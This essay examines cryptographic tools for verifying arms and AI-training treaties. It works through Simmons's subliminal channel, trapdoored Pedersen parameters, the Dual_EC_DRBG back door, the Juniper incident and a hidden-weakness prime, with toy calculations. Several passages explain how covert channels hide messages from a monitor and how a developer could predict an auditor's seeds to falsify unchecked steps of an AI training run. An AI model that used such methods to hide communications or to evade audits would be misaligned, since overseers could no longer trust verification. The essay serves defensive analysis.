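# Trusted setups, backdoored parameters and long-lived cryptography in treaty verification

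## What treaty verification asks of cryptography

Treaty verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Secrecy makes this difficult between rival states. A government may be willing to prove that it has no more missiles than it promised but unwilling to reveal where they are. A government that has accepted limits on training AI systems will not hand its models to a competitor for inspection. Cryptography can ease part of this conflict by letting a state publish short values that tie it to its secret records and later prove facts about those records without revealing them. An American weapons laboratory studied early forms of this idea for nuclear treaties, and researchers now propose much more elaborate ones for agreements on AI.

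Many of these cryptographic tools depend on public parameters, the fixed numbers, curves, points or strings that all users of a scheme share. A dishonest person who chooses the parameters may keep a trapdoor, which is secret knowledge about them that lets only its holder break the scheme. Some schemes need a trusted setup, a way of generating parameters that also creates a secret, which someone must then destroy. Nearly all the tools also depend on some mathematical problem staying hard for as long as the treaty relies on them.

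### The tools, applied to a missile field

A state with 1,000 missile silos might promise to fill no more than 500. That state is the prover, the party that shows it complies, and the rival that checks is the verifier, though under a mutual treaty each state has both roles.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256) so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. An inspector who keeps the hash of a silo's logbook can check years later whether the logbook they are shown is the original.

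A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. A prover can commit to the word "full" or "empty" for a silo by adding a long random string to the word and publishing the hash of the result. It discloses the string only when it opens the commitment. Without the string, the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. The commitment is binding if the prover cannot open it to different data, so it cannot change a silo's declaration from full to empty just before an inspection. The commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the data, so a verifier holding all 1,000 commitments still does not know where the missiles are.

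A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. The prover hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, called the root. For 1,000 silos this takes ten levels. To open the commitment for silo 317, the prover shows that entry and the ten neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. The verifier uses these to recompute the root, and the other 999 entries stay closed.

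Another family of tools uses the discrete logarithm. Raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after division by a prime is easy to do but hard to reverse. With base 5 and prime 23, the exponent 3 gives 125, which leaves remainder 10. Someone who sees only 5, 23 and 10 has to search for the 3. For a well-chosen prime of 600 digits or more, no published method can complete this search on existing computers. A sensor in a silo can therefore keep the exponent inside its sealed case while its owner publishes the remainder, so that outsiders can recognise the sensor but not impersonate it. The base and the prime are public parameters.

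That recognition relies on a digital signature, a value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The state that hosts the sensor can read the report "silo 317: empty" and confirm its origin, but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for instance that at most 500 of the committed silos are full, without revealing anything else. It is sound if the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, so a state with 501 full silos would almost certainly fail. Cryptographers distinguish a proof, which is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, from an argument, which is sound only against one with limited power. A state that had secretly broken the underlying hash function might get 501 full silos past an argument, but the break would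 not help it against a proof in the strict sense. Nearly all the systems short enough for practical use are arguments, although almost everyone calls them zero-knowledge proofs.

### A message hidden in a signature

Verifying a ban on nuclear tests requires instruments, such as seismometers, inside the state under suspicion (the host). The state that receives the data (the monitor) worries that the host will forge it, and the host worries that the monitor's sealed box will send more than the agreed readings. Ordinary encryption would satisfy the monitor but alarm the host, which could not read what the box was sending.

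Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the remedy authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a scheme in which the monitor uses a cipher with two keys and gives the host the decryption key in advance. The host can then read every message before forwarding it but, without the encryption key, can forge one only by guessing. Suppose each message is a 48-bit reading followed by sixteen zeros. Only $2^{48}$ of the $2^{64}$ possible ciphertexts decrypt to a message ending in sixteen zeros, so a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

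Simmons then found a flaw. Suppose the cipher secretly has two encryption keys, and the same decryption key works for both. The host decrypts a message, finds exactly the agreed reading and lets it pass. The receiver encrypts the reading again with each key, sees which ciphertext matches, and learns one extra bit. This weakens security slightly because twice as many ciphertexts are now valid, which doubles a forger's chance of success to one in 32,768. Simmons named this the subliminal channel because the extra bit travels in full view of a host who has no practical way to detect it.

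This mattered in a missile count much like the one above. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would have carried signatures that the United States could not forge. The first subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits per message, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The evidence for the episode is thin. A ScienceBlogs post, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), notes that Simmons's recollections are its only source and that a reader who knows Cold War missiles doubts the background. The same post reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick workable in theory but easy to prevent in practice.

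The mathematics does not depend on the anecdote. Simmons's 1985 paper hides a message in the signature scheme of Taher ElGamal, which uses discrete logarithms. The signer has a public prime $p$ and base $g$, a secret exponent $u$, and a public key $k = g^u$. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$, computes $x = g^r$, and solves

$$m = ux + ry \pmod{p-1}$$

for $y$. The signed message is $(m, x, y)$, and anyone can check that $k^x x^y = g^m$ modulo $p$. Nothing in the check depends on how the signer chose $r$. So the signer puts the covert message there, and a confederate who knows $u$ solves the same equation for $r$.

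With the toy numbers from before ($p = 23$, $g = 5$, $u = 3$, $k = 10$), let the agreed reading be 8 and the covert message 7. Then $x = 5^7 = 17$ modulo 23, and the equation gives $y = 19$. The host sees (8, 17, 19), computes $10^{17} \cdot 17^{19}$ and $5^8$, gets 16 both times and approves. The confederate subtracts $3 \cdot 17$ from 8, divides by 19 modulo 22, and recovers 7. Simmons points out that at full scale the hidden channel carries as much information as the open one.

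Sandia reached a design that Simmons considered satisfactory. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) chains together two or more authentication channels, one from each party. Each party needs to trust only the channel it contributed, and forging data undetected would require all the parties to collude. The result assumes that the sensors work and that cheating happens only in the data. Signatures then became the usual choice for test-ban monitoring. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key authentication at all critical stations. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, also from Sandia, describes a hardware module that signs compliance data under the American Digital Signature Standard. That standard is derived from ElGamal's scheme, in which Simmons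 had hidden messages.

### A zero-knowledge design for AI training

An AI agreement would require much more than a signed sensor reading. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design in which a developer (the prover) would prove to an auditor (the verifier) that a whole training run followed a declared procedure and stayed under a declared amount of computation. The model's architecture, data and weights (the numbers it learns) would remain private.

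Before training, the developer commits to three things: a machine-readable specification of one training step, the dataset and the initial weights. With $H$ a hash function and $\Vert$ for joining strings end to end, the published value is

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\Vert\, \text{root}(\text{dataset}) \,\Vert\, \text{root}(\text{initial weights})\big).$$

The auditor also commits to a random audit seed, which later determines which parts of the run are checked. The commitment is binding, so the auditor can't change the seed to treat the developer unfairly, and hiding, so the developer can't learn which parts of the run it can safely falsify. In an opening test called the genesis proof, the auditor names some items in the committed dataset, and the developer must run one full training step on them and prove that it did. This links the developer's commitment to real hardware.

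During training, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots of six tensors (large arrays of numbers) in each layer of the model at every step, and link the roots into a public chain. The roots alone would prove little, because a developer could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. The design therefore adds network taps, ideally owned by the auditor, that independently hash the traffic on the cables between machines.

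When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain to freeze the record, and opens the seed only after that. The developer reloads the weights for each selected step, runs the step again and feeds the values to a zkVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a given program ran correctly on private input. Here the program is a public checker that tests each value against its Merkle root, recomputes the sampled arithmetic down to the rounding, and checks values that crossed a cable against the tap's hash. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes without seeing any of the weights.

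The checker recomputes only a sample of the entries, because Peigné and colleagues put the cost of checking every one beyond current proof systems. If a fraction $f$ of the entries in a tensor is wrong and the auditor checks $k$ entries at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is $(1-f)^k$. For $f = 1\%$ and $k = 4{,}605$:

$$0.99^{4605} = e^{4605 \ln 0.99} \approx e^{-46.3} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

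(The figure 4,605 comes from the shortcut $\ln(10^{20})/0.01$. The exact formula needs 4,583.)

This guarantee is strong when cheating corrupts many entries, but weaker when it corrupts few. If only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the same 4,605 checks miss them all about one time in a hundred. The steps are also sampled. If 1% of all steps are corrupt and 1,000 are checked, the chance of missing every corrupt step is $0.99^{1000}$, or about $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, but a single corrupt step in a run of 100,000 has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The paper calls the result "detection-grade" and describes it as an argument in the cryptographic sense.

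Their bound on the total chance of error shows where the cryptography enters. Simplified, it reads

$$\varepsilon \le T\varepsilon_{\text{bind}} + \varepsilon_{\text{entries}} + (1-\alpha)^{k} + (1+k)\,\varepsilon_{\text{zkVM}} + \dots$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ the corrupt share of them, $k$ now the number of steps checked, and $\varepsilon_{\text{entries}}$ the chance of missing bad entries inside a checked step. The remaining terms are the chances of breaking a commitment, the zkVM's proof system, the seed commitment or the auditor's signature. The sampling figures matter only while those terms are close to zero. A developer who can open a Merkle root in two ways has no reason to fear 4,605 checks or 4 million. It waits for the seed, sees which entries the auditor wants, and supplies correct values for exactly those. The taps would limit the damage somewhat, because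 they use SHA-256 while the developer's own roots use a different hash function, Poseidon, which is cheaper to handle inside a proof. Breaking Poseidon alone would free the developer to lie about values that stay inside one machine, but not about those that cross a tapped cable.

Peigné and colleagues discuss neither rigged parameters nor the decades a treaty might last. They mention setup only in passing. Their glossary, for example, notes that Groth16, a proof system they mention as a possible outer wrapper, requires a structured reference string (the public output of a trusted setup), but they don't say who would generate it. The omission is understandable because they have a more pressing problem. Nobody has yet shown a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of training, the half that computes how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually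 use. Peigné and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and estimate about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept.

### Designs that lean less on proofs

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, sketches a system in which simple, non-programmable taps send the verifier signed hashes of a data centre's traffic, while the prover stores the traffic itself. The verifier can later challenge a random sample. Under the preferred plan, the challenged data goes into an air-gapped room inside the prover's own facility. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation, and no verdict leaves the room unless their results match.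 Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup option, for when they mature.

The required statistical confidence is also lower. Cankaya assumes a cheat who must never get caught and would be deterred by a fair chance of detection. On that assumption, 300 checks are already useful, because they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report if 1% of reports are false.

Much of the design addresses Simmons's old worry that the sealed box could send hidden messages. The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes each hash. The taps add no timestamps, because the last digits could carry a message. The prover cannot recompute a randomised signature, and Simmons hid his covert text in the random part, so the tap would need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

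Plan A relies on cryptography only for the binding of the hashes and the security of the signatures. The hashes may have to remain binding for a long time, because Cankaya wants verifiers to return to old records with better software. Cankaya says verifiers can issue challenges "at any future point in time" as long as the hashes and the original data are in storage, but the hash function must also still be binding when they do. Cankaya mentions trusted setup once, in reporting a survey's finding that two families of proof systems do without it.

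*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, which spread the risk further: security features inside AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Cryptography matters most in the chip layer, where secure boot and confidential computing depend on keys and signatures, and it plays some part in analysing tap data. A whistleblower's report would keep its value if SHA-256 were broken. But the personnel layers are the ones whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are. The summary's shortlist of open research problems covers chip designs, taps, sensors, tamper-proof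 enclosures and red teaming (paid attacks on one's own system). It omits the choice and lifetime of cryptographic parameters, though it is drawn from a longer catalogue.

### How the mathematics could fail

A state could know a trapdoor from the first day because it chose the scheme's parameters or pressured the committee that did. The scheme would still be as strong as advertised against everyone else. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. In a treaty, such a state could forge proofs while its rival could not, and the rival might never discover this, however much it tested the scheme.

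Even if the parameters are honestly chosen, the underlying problem could be weaker than the public believes. For example, the most attractive subliminal channel in Simmons's 1985 paper used a new signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, which J. M. Pollard broke in the week after Simmons presented the work. Pollard disclosed his result, but a codebreaking agency that found the same attack would have good reason to keep it secret and let the treaty continue. Choosing parameters more carefully would not help if the attack worked for all of them.

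A scheme could also be secure when the states sign the treaty but fail while it is still in force. The most obvious cause would be a large quantum computer, which could compute discrete logarithms. The parties may at least get a public warning and switch to a different scheme. But they cannot recall the commitments and proofs already in a rival's archive, and the rival will be able to learn the contents of any whose secrecy depended on the broken problem.

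## How a public parameter can hide a back door

Suppose two rival states commit to their silo declarations with a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. The scheme needs two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, in a setting where discrete logarithms are hard to compute. To commit to a value $m$, the prover picks a random $r$ and publishes

$$C = g^m h^r.$$

The state opens the commitment by revealing $m$ and $r$, and the verifier recomputes $C$. The scheme suits a missile count because multiplying commitments adds the values inside them, which helps the state prove a total without opening any individual entry.

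For example, suppose the commitments are remainders modulo 23, with $g = 2$ and $h = 13$. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps because $2^{11}$ leaves remainder 1. The prover uses 1 for "full" and 0 for "empty". To commit to "full" with $r = 5$, the prover publishes the remainder of $2 \cdot 13^5$, which is 8.

Now suppose the prover also chose $h$, and did so by computing $2^7 = 128$, which leaves remainder 13. It knows that $h = g^t$ with $t = 7$, so for this prover the commitment is just $2^{m + 7r}$. Any pair $(m, r)$ with the same value of $m + 7r$ modulo 11 will open it. The honest opening gives $1 + 35 = 36$, remainder 3. The pair $m = 0$, $r = 2$ gives 14, also remainder 3. So the prover announces "empty" with $r = 2$, the verifier computes $13^2$, gets 8, and accepts. In general, a prover who knows $t$ can switch from $m$ to any $m'$ by using

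$$r' = r + \frac{m - m'}{t} \pmod q,$$

where $q$ is the number of steps after which exponents repeat (11 here).

The trapdoor breaks binding but not hiding. For each $m$ exactly one $r$ produces a given $C$, so 8 is as consistent with "full" as with "empty", and knowing $t$ does not help a verifier tell which was committed. The trapdoor helps a cheating prover, and under a mutual treaty the state that chose $h$ will be a prover too. If that state cheats, it should open each commitment only once, because anyone who sees two different openings of the same commitment can solve the equation above for $t$, which would expose the fraud and give everyone the trapdoor.

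### What counts as a backdoored parameter

Nothing about the number 13 is suspicious, because every candidate for $h$ in this small system equals $2^t$ for some $t$. The same holds at full scale. Testing $h$ therefore cannot show whether the scheme is safe, because safety depends on whether anybody knows $t$.

A parameter is backdoored if someone generated it together with a trapdoor and kept the trapdoor. The parameter must look like an honestly chosen one, and the scheme must stay as hard to break as claimed for everyone without the trapdoor.

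A backdoored parameter differs from a weak algorithm, which anyone clever enough to find the attack can break, as Pollard broke the Ong–Schnorr–Shamir signatures. It also differs from a planted software bug, which makes a program depart from its specification, so a patient reader of the code can find it. A stolen key is a secret that a legitimate owner was supposed to have, and the theft endangers that owner until they replace the key. A backdoored parameter exposes every user at once, even if the code is perfect, because someone holds a secret that nobody was supposed to have.

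### Dual_EC_DRBG, step by step

The best-documented case of a suspected back door is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short), an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking bits. Such a generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state, which it updates after each output, and anyone who learns the state can compute all later output.

Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, the set of solutions $(x, y)$ of an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, taken modulo a large prime. A geometric rule adds two points of the curve to give a third, and $sP$ means the sum of $s$ copies of $P$. Computing $sP$ is quick, but recovering $s$ from $P$ and $sP$ is the discrete logarithm problem in another form. No published method can solve it on existing computers for this curve, which uses 256-bit numbers.

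The public parameters are the curve and two points on it, $P$ and $Q$. Write $x(\cdot)$ for the first coordinate of a point. From a state $s_0$, the generator computes

$$s_1 = x(s_0P), \qquad r_1 = x(s_1Q), \qquad s_2 = x(s_1P).$$

The generator drops the top 16 bits of $r_1$, outputs the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes), and continues from $s_2$. It uses the point $P$ to update the state and the point $Q$ to produce the output.

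Suppose an attacker knows a number $d$ with $P = dQ$ and sees one output. The attacker tries all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ values for the missing bits. About half give a valid first coordinate, and for each of those the curve equation supplies the second coordinate up to its sign, which turns out not to matter. One of the candidates is the true point $R = s_1Q$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives

$$dR = d\,s_1Q = s_1(dQ) = s_1P,$$

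and the first coordinate of $s_1P$ is $s_2$, the next state. A couple of bytes from the following output are usually enough to eliminate the wrong candidates. From then on the attacker can compute every later output, though not the earlier ones.

A toy version of this can use the numbers from the silo commitment. It uses powers modulo 23 instead of multiples of points, omits the truncation, and sets $P = 13$ and $Q = 2$, so that $P = Q^7 \bmod 23$. From state 5, the generator outputs $2^5 \bmod 23 = 9$ and moves to state $13^5 \bmod 23 = 4$. An eavesdropper who sees the 9 and knows the 7 can compute the new state, $9^7 \bmod 23 = 4$, and predict the next output, $2^4 = 16$.

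Nobody outside the designers' circle knows $d$ for the official points, so researchers have had to test the attack with their own points. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, found that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe a larger test, which they ran with seven other researchers on commercial software for encrypted web connections. A 16-processor cluster broke one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Microsoft's SChannel took up to three hours.

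Those times vary because the attack needs a long unbroken run of raw output, and whether a protocol reveals one depends on ordinary design details. The original 2006 standard let users mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. This often broke the back door by cutting the link between a short output and the next state. A revision of March 2007 added one more state update at the end of each request, before any new input went in. This restored the link, and the attacker had only to guess the input. The official reason was to protect past outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done that better. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which would have made web connections disclose more random bytes. It would have reduced the typical attack from about $2^{31}$ steps to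 $2^{15}$, but like the 2007 revision, it doesn't look like an attack to someone who doesn't know about $d$.

### How the points entered the standards

The general method was public before Dual EC. According to the timeline in *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived web page on the algorithm, Adam Young and Moti Yung showed at the Crypto 1997 conference how to build back doors into discrete-logarithm systems.

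The points came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American civilian standards body, confirms their origin in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015). NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it.

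In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished standard for random generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC with the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included the algorithm in 2005. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". The case matters for a treaty because it shows that letting countries vote on a long technical text is poor protection against one bad constant inside it.

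Several people noticed the problem early. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where $Q$ came from. Johnson replied that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the trapdoor. Johnson also said that the NSA had vetoed a more open way of generating $Q$ and had forbidden him to discuss the idea publicly. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described the back door and a way to avoid it. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to the American standards committee that year.

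NIST published its standard in June 2006 anyway. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but advised them not to, and a separate rule allowed official validation only for products that used the supplied points. Cryptographers had meanwhile shown that the output was slightly biased, an ordinary flaw that anyone can observe. NIST did not adopt the obvious fix, discarding more bits of each output, which would also have closed the back door.

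Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the attack widely known in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. That November, Bruce Schneier warned a general audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial products included the algorithm, and BSAFE used it by default, although most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after these warnings.

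In September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014 it announced that it was removing Dual EC from the draft standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it published the final text in June 2015. NIST's reputation survived better than one might expect, and Kostyuk and Landau (2022) set out to explain why it remained a successful international supplier of strong cryptography.

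### What the record shows about intent

The mathematics proves that whoever generated the points could have kept $d$, but not that the NSA did. In their 2007 slides, Shumow and Ferguson expressly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and said they did not know whether the designer had $d$.

More documentary evidence has since emerged. By Kelsey's account, the NSA told the standards committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The email about Johnson's gag and the rule that steered users to the NSA's points are both public. The leaked material goes further, but the public knows it through journalists' descriptions. Ball and colleagues wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the weakness, and quoted a statement in one memo that the NSA became the standard's "sole editor". They also described a programme, costing more than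 $250 million a year, to influence commercial products so that the agency could exploit them.

The evidence that RSA Security was paid comes from anonymous sources. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two sources familiar with a $10 million contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. RSA (2013) said that it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and denied any contract to incorporate a generator that it knew to be flawed. That denial is about what RSA knew and intended, so it doesn't settle whether the company was paid. It is also consistent with the account of some of Menn's sources, who said that government officials had misled the company.

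Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to pick their own points. The last claim fits badly with the validation rule, and the payment, if it happened, fits badly with the expectation that nobody else would use the algorithm. The Defense Department reviewed Certicom's patent application and recommended against keeping it secret, which is slight evidence against a deliberate back door, although a secrecy order might have alerted Certicom to the importance of its discovery.

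After another retired NSA official defended the agency's conduct in a mathematical journal, a letter organised by Reyzin (2015) observed that the defence never directly denied the back door. The inference that the NSA deliberately created and kept $d$ is therefore strong, though still an inference. It is much less clear how often the agency used it, if at all. States negotiating a treaty would not need to settle either point, because the fact that a rival could have kept the trapdoor is reason enough to reject its parameters.

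### Juniper and the change of owner

Juniper Networks makes NetScreen devices, which carry encrypted connections between offices across the public internet. In December 2015 the company announced, giving few details, that it had found unauthorised code in the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, that could let an attacker decrypt those connections.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, worked out what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS versions. In 2012 someone had made decryption possible by replacing only the first coordinate of $Q$ and the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. The rest of the code needed for decryption to work was already in ScreenOS.

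In 2013, Juniper told customers that its use of Dual EC was safe for two reasons. The company used its own $Q$ instead of the NSA's, and it passed the output through a second, conventional generator, X9.31, so that no raw Dual EC output should have left the device. Juniper never showed how it had generated its $Q$, so the first safeguard depended on trust in the company. By 2013, the devices were also shipping with the intruder's $Q$ in place of Juniper's.

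The second safeguard, a generator called X9.31, never took effect. Its routine was meant to fill a 32-byte buffer eight bytes at a time, with a counter to track its progress. Just before the filling loop started, another routine fetched 32 bytes from Dual EC to refresh X9.31's seed, put them in the same buffer and left the same counter at 32. The loop therefore ended before its first step, and the device sent out raw Dual EC output. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the flaw. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this routine also missed it at first.

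Other changes made the failure exploitable. Their later article, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), traces them to one release in October 2008. That release introduced Dual EC and the shared counter, and made the generator refresh itself on every call instead of every 10,000. It also lengthened the random values that a device sends unencrypted when setting up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. Recovering the state is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes. As far as outsiders know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a $Q$ for which they knew $d$, and decrypted three test connections using only the recorded traffic of each.

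Codebreaking agencies call the kind of access that Dual EC offers NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The idea is that a back door does little harm if it needs a key that only its owner has. Critics usually answer that someone may steal the key. The Juniper intruder didn't need to steal $d$, because replacing $Q$ allowed the intruder to choose a new $d$. Between 2012 and 2015 the power to read this traffic passed from whoever knew Juniper's original $d$, if anyone did, to the intruder. The new output was indistinguishable from the old, so no statistical test could have revealed the change. Juniper first responded by restoring its old $Q$, and promised to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

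A defender of NOBUS could correctly reply that an intruder with access to the source code might have planted almost anything, and a secret administrator password did turn up in later ScreenOS releases. But Checkoway and colleagues argue that building a decryption capability from scratch would have taken a series of invasive changes, each of which a reviewer might notice, whereas replacing a constant takes almost none. The incident also suggests a simple precaution for a treaty. The parties could print the parameters in an annex and each compare its equipment with the printed text. This would make a silent swap difficult, but it would not help if the printed values were rigged from the start.

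Some back doors remain exclusive to their owners for a long time. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the American CIA and the West German intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades, the company sold machines with deliberately weakened algorithms to governments around the world. Its customers had to trust a sealed product from one supplier, and a rival codebreaker who worked out the weakness could have exploited it too. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Wary rivals like these would have to use a treaty's public parameters, since both sides must use the same ones. A trapdoor in those parameters would remain exclusive to its owner even after every expert had studied the design.

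### When the inspected state can predict the inspection

An inspector who checks a sample must choose it at random, so a back door in the inspector's random number generator can defeat an inspection without breaking any commitment or proof. This could happen if the auditor in Peigné and colleagues' design for AI training drew its secret seeds from a generator like Dual EC and the developer's government knew $d$.

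The first audit goes normally. At the end, the auditor reveals its 32-byte seed, as the protocol requires, and this exposes a run of the generator's raw output. The government tries the 65,536 possibilities and recovers the generator's state. For the second audit, the auditor draws a new seed and a random string to hide it, and publishes a hash of the two together. The government runs its own copy of the generator forward, hashing each predicted seed and string, until a match with the published hash confirms the prediction. Before the second training run begins, the developer can know which steps and entries the auditor will check, and it can falsify others.

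The same trick would work on a missile field. Suppose a state declares 500 of its 1,000 silos empty, but 100 of those hold missiles. An inspector who opens 20 of the 1,000 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If the state can predict the 20 before it commits to its declarations, it can make those entries true and put the 100 false ones elsewhere. The inspector's chance then falls to zero, and opening 200 silos would not raise it if the state could predict those too. Every commitment opens correctly, so the inspector has no reason for suspicion.

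This attack works only if the generator's state carries over from one audit to the next, so an inspector can prevent it by generating each seed from fresh physical randomness, such as dice. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing a generator's output before disclosing it. An auditor who used only the hashed output as seeds would never publish the raw bytes that the attack needs. But ScreenOS was also supposed to filter its generator's output and didn't, so somebody would need to confirm that the hashing actually runs. Their suggestion to use separate generators for public and secret values would not help here, because every seed starts out secret and later becomes public.

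Predictable numbers would also endanger the signatures on sensor data. A host that can predict the random number $r$ in ElGamal's equation, $m = ux + ry$ modulo $p - 1$, can usually solve for the secret key $u$, the only remaining unknown. In the earlier toy signature (8, 17, 19), with $r = 7$, the equation becomes $17u = 7$ modulo 22, so $u = 3$. The host can then sign "silo 317: empty" whenever it likes. The American Digital Signature Standard, which Sandia's hardware module used for treaty data, has the same weakness. Bernstein and colleagues note that one known random number reveals the signer's key. The single-valid-signature schemes that would suit Cankaya's taps would also remove this danger, provided that signing uses no random number.

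## Showing that parameters were chosen innocently

The trapdoors in Pedersen's scheme and in Dual EC were secret relations between two public values, but a single prime can also hide a weakness. This matters for signed treaty data because ElGamal's scheme and the Digital Signature Standard both work modulo a prime that somebody has to pick. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) built a prime with a hidden weakness, exploited it, and asked whether anyone else could have noticed it.

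### A prime with a trapdoor

The best published way to compute discrete logarithms modulo a large prime $p$ is the number field sieve. The user first finds two polynomials, $f$ and $g$, that share a root modulo $p$, then collects millions of pairs of integers for which two numbers computed from $f$ and $g$ both factor into small primes. Each pair yields an equation, and solving all the equations together gives the logarithms. Small numbers factor into small primes far more often than large ones, so the method runs much faster if the polynomials have small coefficients. A few primes have a pair of polynomials with very small coefficients, but for most primes nobody knows of such a pair.

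Daniel Gordon noticed in 1992 that a designer can work backwards, choosing a good pair first and deriving the prime from it. Take $f = 2x^2 - x + 2$ and $g = 5x - 7$, whose root is $7/5$. Putting $7/5$ into $f$ and clearing the denominators gives

$$2 \cdot 7^2 - 7 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 5^2 = 113,$$

which is prime, and modulo 113 the two polynomials share a root. The designer publishes 113 and keeps $f$ and $g$.

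Fried and colleagues used an $f$ of degree six with coefficients of at most four digits, and a $g$ with two coefficients of 51 digits each. The resulting prime $p$ has 1,024 bits, or 309 digits. They also made sure that $p - 1$ had a 160-bit prime factor, as was normal for the Digital Signature Standard. Making the prime took 12 core-hours.

Exploiting the trapdoor took two months on academic computers, or about 400 core-years. Nearly all of that work is needed only once per prime. Afterwards the team could compute the logarithm of any number in 80 minutes, so a real attacker could have extracted one signing key after another. Another team had recently used about 5,000 core-years on a 768-bit prime with no trapdoor. With the hidden polynomials, the first team broke a much longer prime using less than a tenth of that computation.

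An outsider who guesses $f$ can confirm the guess quickly by computing the roots of $f$ modulo $p$ and checking whether one of them is a ratio of two unusually small numbers. But Fried and colleagues used a kind of polynomial with slightly more than $2^{80}$ possibilities. Testing them all would take more work than a direct attack on the 160-bit factor, which takes about $2^{80}$ steps and works just as well against primes with no trapdoor. They looked for a shortcut and found none. They also searched more than two million primes in real use for clumsily hidden polynomials, and found only primes whose special form was already obvious. This search would not have detected a prime whose designer had followed Gordon's advice.

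Most members of a panel at the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 thought that an undetectable trapdoor would be hard to build. That was reasonable for the 512-bit primes and sieving methods of the time, but better algorithms and longer primes later removed the difficulty. States drafting a thirty-year treaty should therefore give little weight to a committee's opinion that nobody could hide a trapdoor in a particular number. Fried and colleagues estimated that computing discrete logarithms for a 2,048-bit prime with the same kind of trapdoor would take 6.4 billion core-years. They considered this out of reach for the near future, but it is far less computation than a prime of that size should require.

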